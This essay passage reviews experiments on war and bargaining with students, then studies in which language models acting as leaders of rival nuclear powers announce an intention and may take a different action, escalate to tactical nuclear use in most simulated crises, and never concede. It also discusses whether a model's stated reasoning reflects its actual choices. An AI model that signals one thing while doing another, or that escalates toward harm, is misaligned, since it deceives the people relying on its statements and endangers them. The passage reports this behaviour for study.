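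The design did not let the students keep the peace by reducing their spending on weapons, negotiating an unequal split or changing their minds after the first round. The damage from a fight was also fixed, which is partly why *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) adapted the experiment. The paper argues that a war may look less attractive if it is expected to cause more damage later.

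Repetition had the opposite effect when defeat was not final. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014) reports an experiment in which players divided their resources between producing and taking what others had produced. Players who met repeatedly put much less into taking, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a good deal of initial conflict. To stop fighting, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources. Restraint could benefit players because a defeated opponent could still respond in later rounds, unlike in McBride and Skaperdas's game, where a defeated player could do nothing.

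### A rival that is about to grow stronger

A longer future can also encourage an attack, because an agent that expects to weaken has more to lose by waiting. Tingley tested this with another 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In each round, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1. B could accept the offer or force a lottery, which cost each player 0.2 and gave the winner the whole prize in that round and every later one. B had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 percent after that.

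Half of the students played with a 0.3 chance of another round and half with a 0.7 chance. When the chance is 0.7, fighting in the first round is worth about 2.13 to B. Accepting is worth only 1.56 even if A offers the entire prize, because A will offer much less once it is stronger. B should therefore always fight. When the chance is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.80 and accepting can be worth up to 1.07, so A can avoid a fight by offering at least 0.73.

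The students went through the experiment twice. The second time, those in the B role rejected 63 percent of first-round offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.08). Over both repetitions, the figures were 58 and 53 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difference was much clearer among generous offers. In the second repetition, B rejected 61 percent of offers of at least 0.7 when the future was long but only 35 percent when it was short. The overall figures are closer partly because many players with a short future offered too little. Their offers averaged 0.56 in the first repetition and 0.63 in the second, below the 0.73 needed for peace. However, the comparison of generous offers is less clean than a comparison of the two whole groups, because players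 chose how much to offer.

So a longer future favors peace when a rival can punish a breach and continuing offers some gain, but it favors war when winning now brings a lasting advantage that waiting would lose. Both experiments used students and small sums of money, which limits what we can infer from them about governments. But they show that people respond to these incentives even without ideology, hatred or secret information to drive them to fight.

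### Paying for peace

A player who expects to lose from a fight might pay the other not to fight. *Why can't we be friends?* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2014) studied contests in which one player could first offer such a payment, but the other could take it and fight anyway. A purely selfish recipient would do so, so a purely selfish proposer would offer nothing. Some players still avoided a contest this way, and larger offers made a fight less likely. Peace was also more common when players had earned their roles than when chance had assigned them. But proposers who had earned their role and failed to buy peace spent more on the fight that followed, which undid some of the benefit.

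Their earlier experiment, *Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (2013), compared payments that bound the recipient not to fight with payments that did not. Binding payments prevented more fights, as the theory of commitment predicts, although recipients still turned down about 30 percent of them. Non-binding payments also helped, partly because players who did fight spent less on fighting. People therefore keep some promises that a selfish player would break, which makes unenforced settlements more stable than the simplest theory predicts. Enforced settlements are less certain than it predicts, because people also reject some bargains that a selfish player would accept.

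### Language models in simulated conflicts

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to make a concession or surrender.

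These results are discouraging for anyone hoping that capable agents will settle. The models avoided giving ground almost regardless of the consequences, even though they had so much to lose from a nuclear war. Their behavior also depended on how long they expected the game to last. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

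In an earlier study, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied the expected length of matches more systematically. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and changed the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's Gemini models cooperated when a match was likely to continue, and hardly ever when it was likely to end at once. OpenAI's models kept cooperating nearly all the time, and less cooperative opponents exploited them. Anthropic's Claude was more likely than the others to resume cooperation after a betrayal.

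The two sets of results are hard to combine because the tournaments and the crises used different models, payoffs, instructions and stories. OpenAI's models looked almost too trusting in the tournaments, while a later one used nuclear weapons in the crises. The crises were also only simulated, and twenty-one games among three models are too few to say much about AI systems in general.

### Calculation, courtesy or imitation

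A model might cooperate because it has inferred that cooperation will get it a better result, because its developers trained it to be agreeable, or because people in similar texts usually cooperate. It might escalate in a nuclear crisis because nuclear crises in novels and war games tend to escalate. Its written reasoning doesn't establish why it made a choice, since a model can imitate both a strategist's choices and the explanation a strategist would give for them.

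The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not the best game for telling these explanations apart, because textbooks and articles often use it to teach that a long future encourages cooperation. A model that has memorized this lesson and a model that calculates the payoffs will both cooperate more as the future grows longer.

McBride and Skaperdas's game would be a better test, because in it a longer future makes fighting more profitable. If weapons take 30 points from each player, a model that maximizes its average points should split when there is only one round and fight when the chance of another round is 0.75. A model trained to be courteous would probably split in both cases. A model that repeats the familiar lesson that long relationships encourage peace would become more peaceful as the future grew longer.

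Tingley ran a similar check on people. Some students played his long-future game before a lecture on repeated games and others played it after. The lecture covered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so students who copied its lesson should have accepted more offers. Students who had heard the lecture were instead 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer of average size, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

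McBride and Skaperdas's paper may be in a model's training data, so experimenters should also change the numbers. When weapons cost each player 30 points, splitting is worth 40 points on average and fighting 55. If weapons cost 5 points instead and the chance of another round stays at 0.5, splitting is worth 90 and fighting 80, so a model that calculates should switch from fighting to splitting. Experimenters could then keep the numbers fixed and change the story from a coin flip between students to a border dispute between nuclear powers. If the model's choices change with the story but not with the cost of weapons, imitation is a more likely explanation than calculation.

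Telling a model to score as many points as possible tests only whether it can find the best move. Experimenters would have to run the same games without that instruction to learn what the model tends to do without an assigned goal. Even then, splitting at the right moments could reflect concern for the other player or only for the model's own score. The last-encounter test described earlier could help separate these motives.
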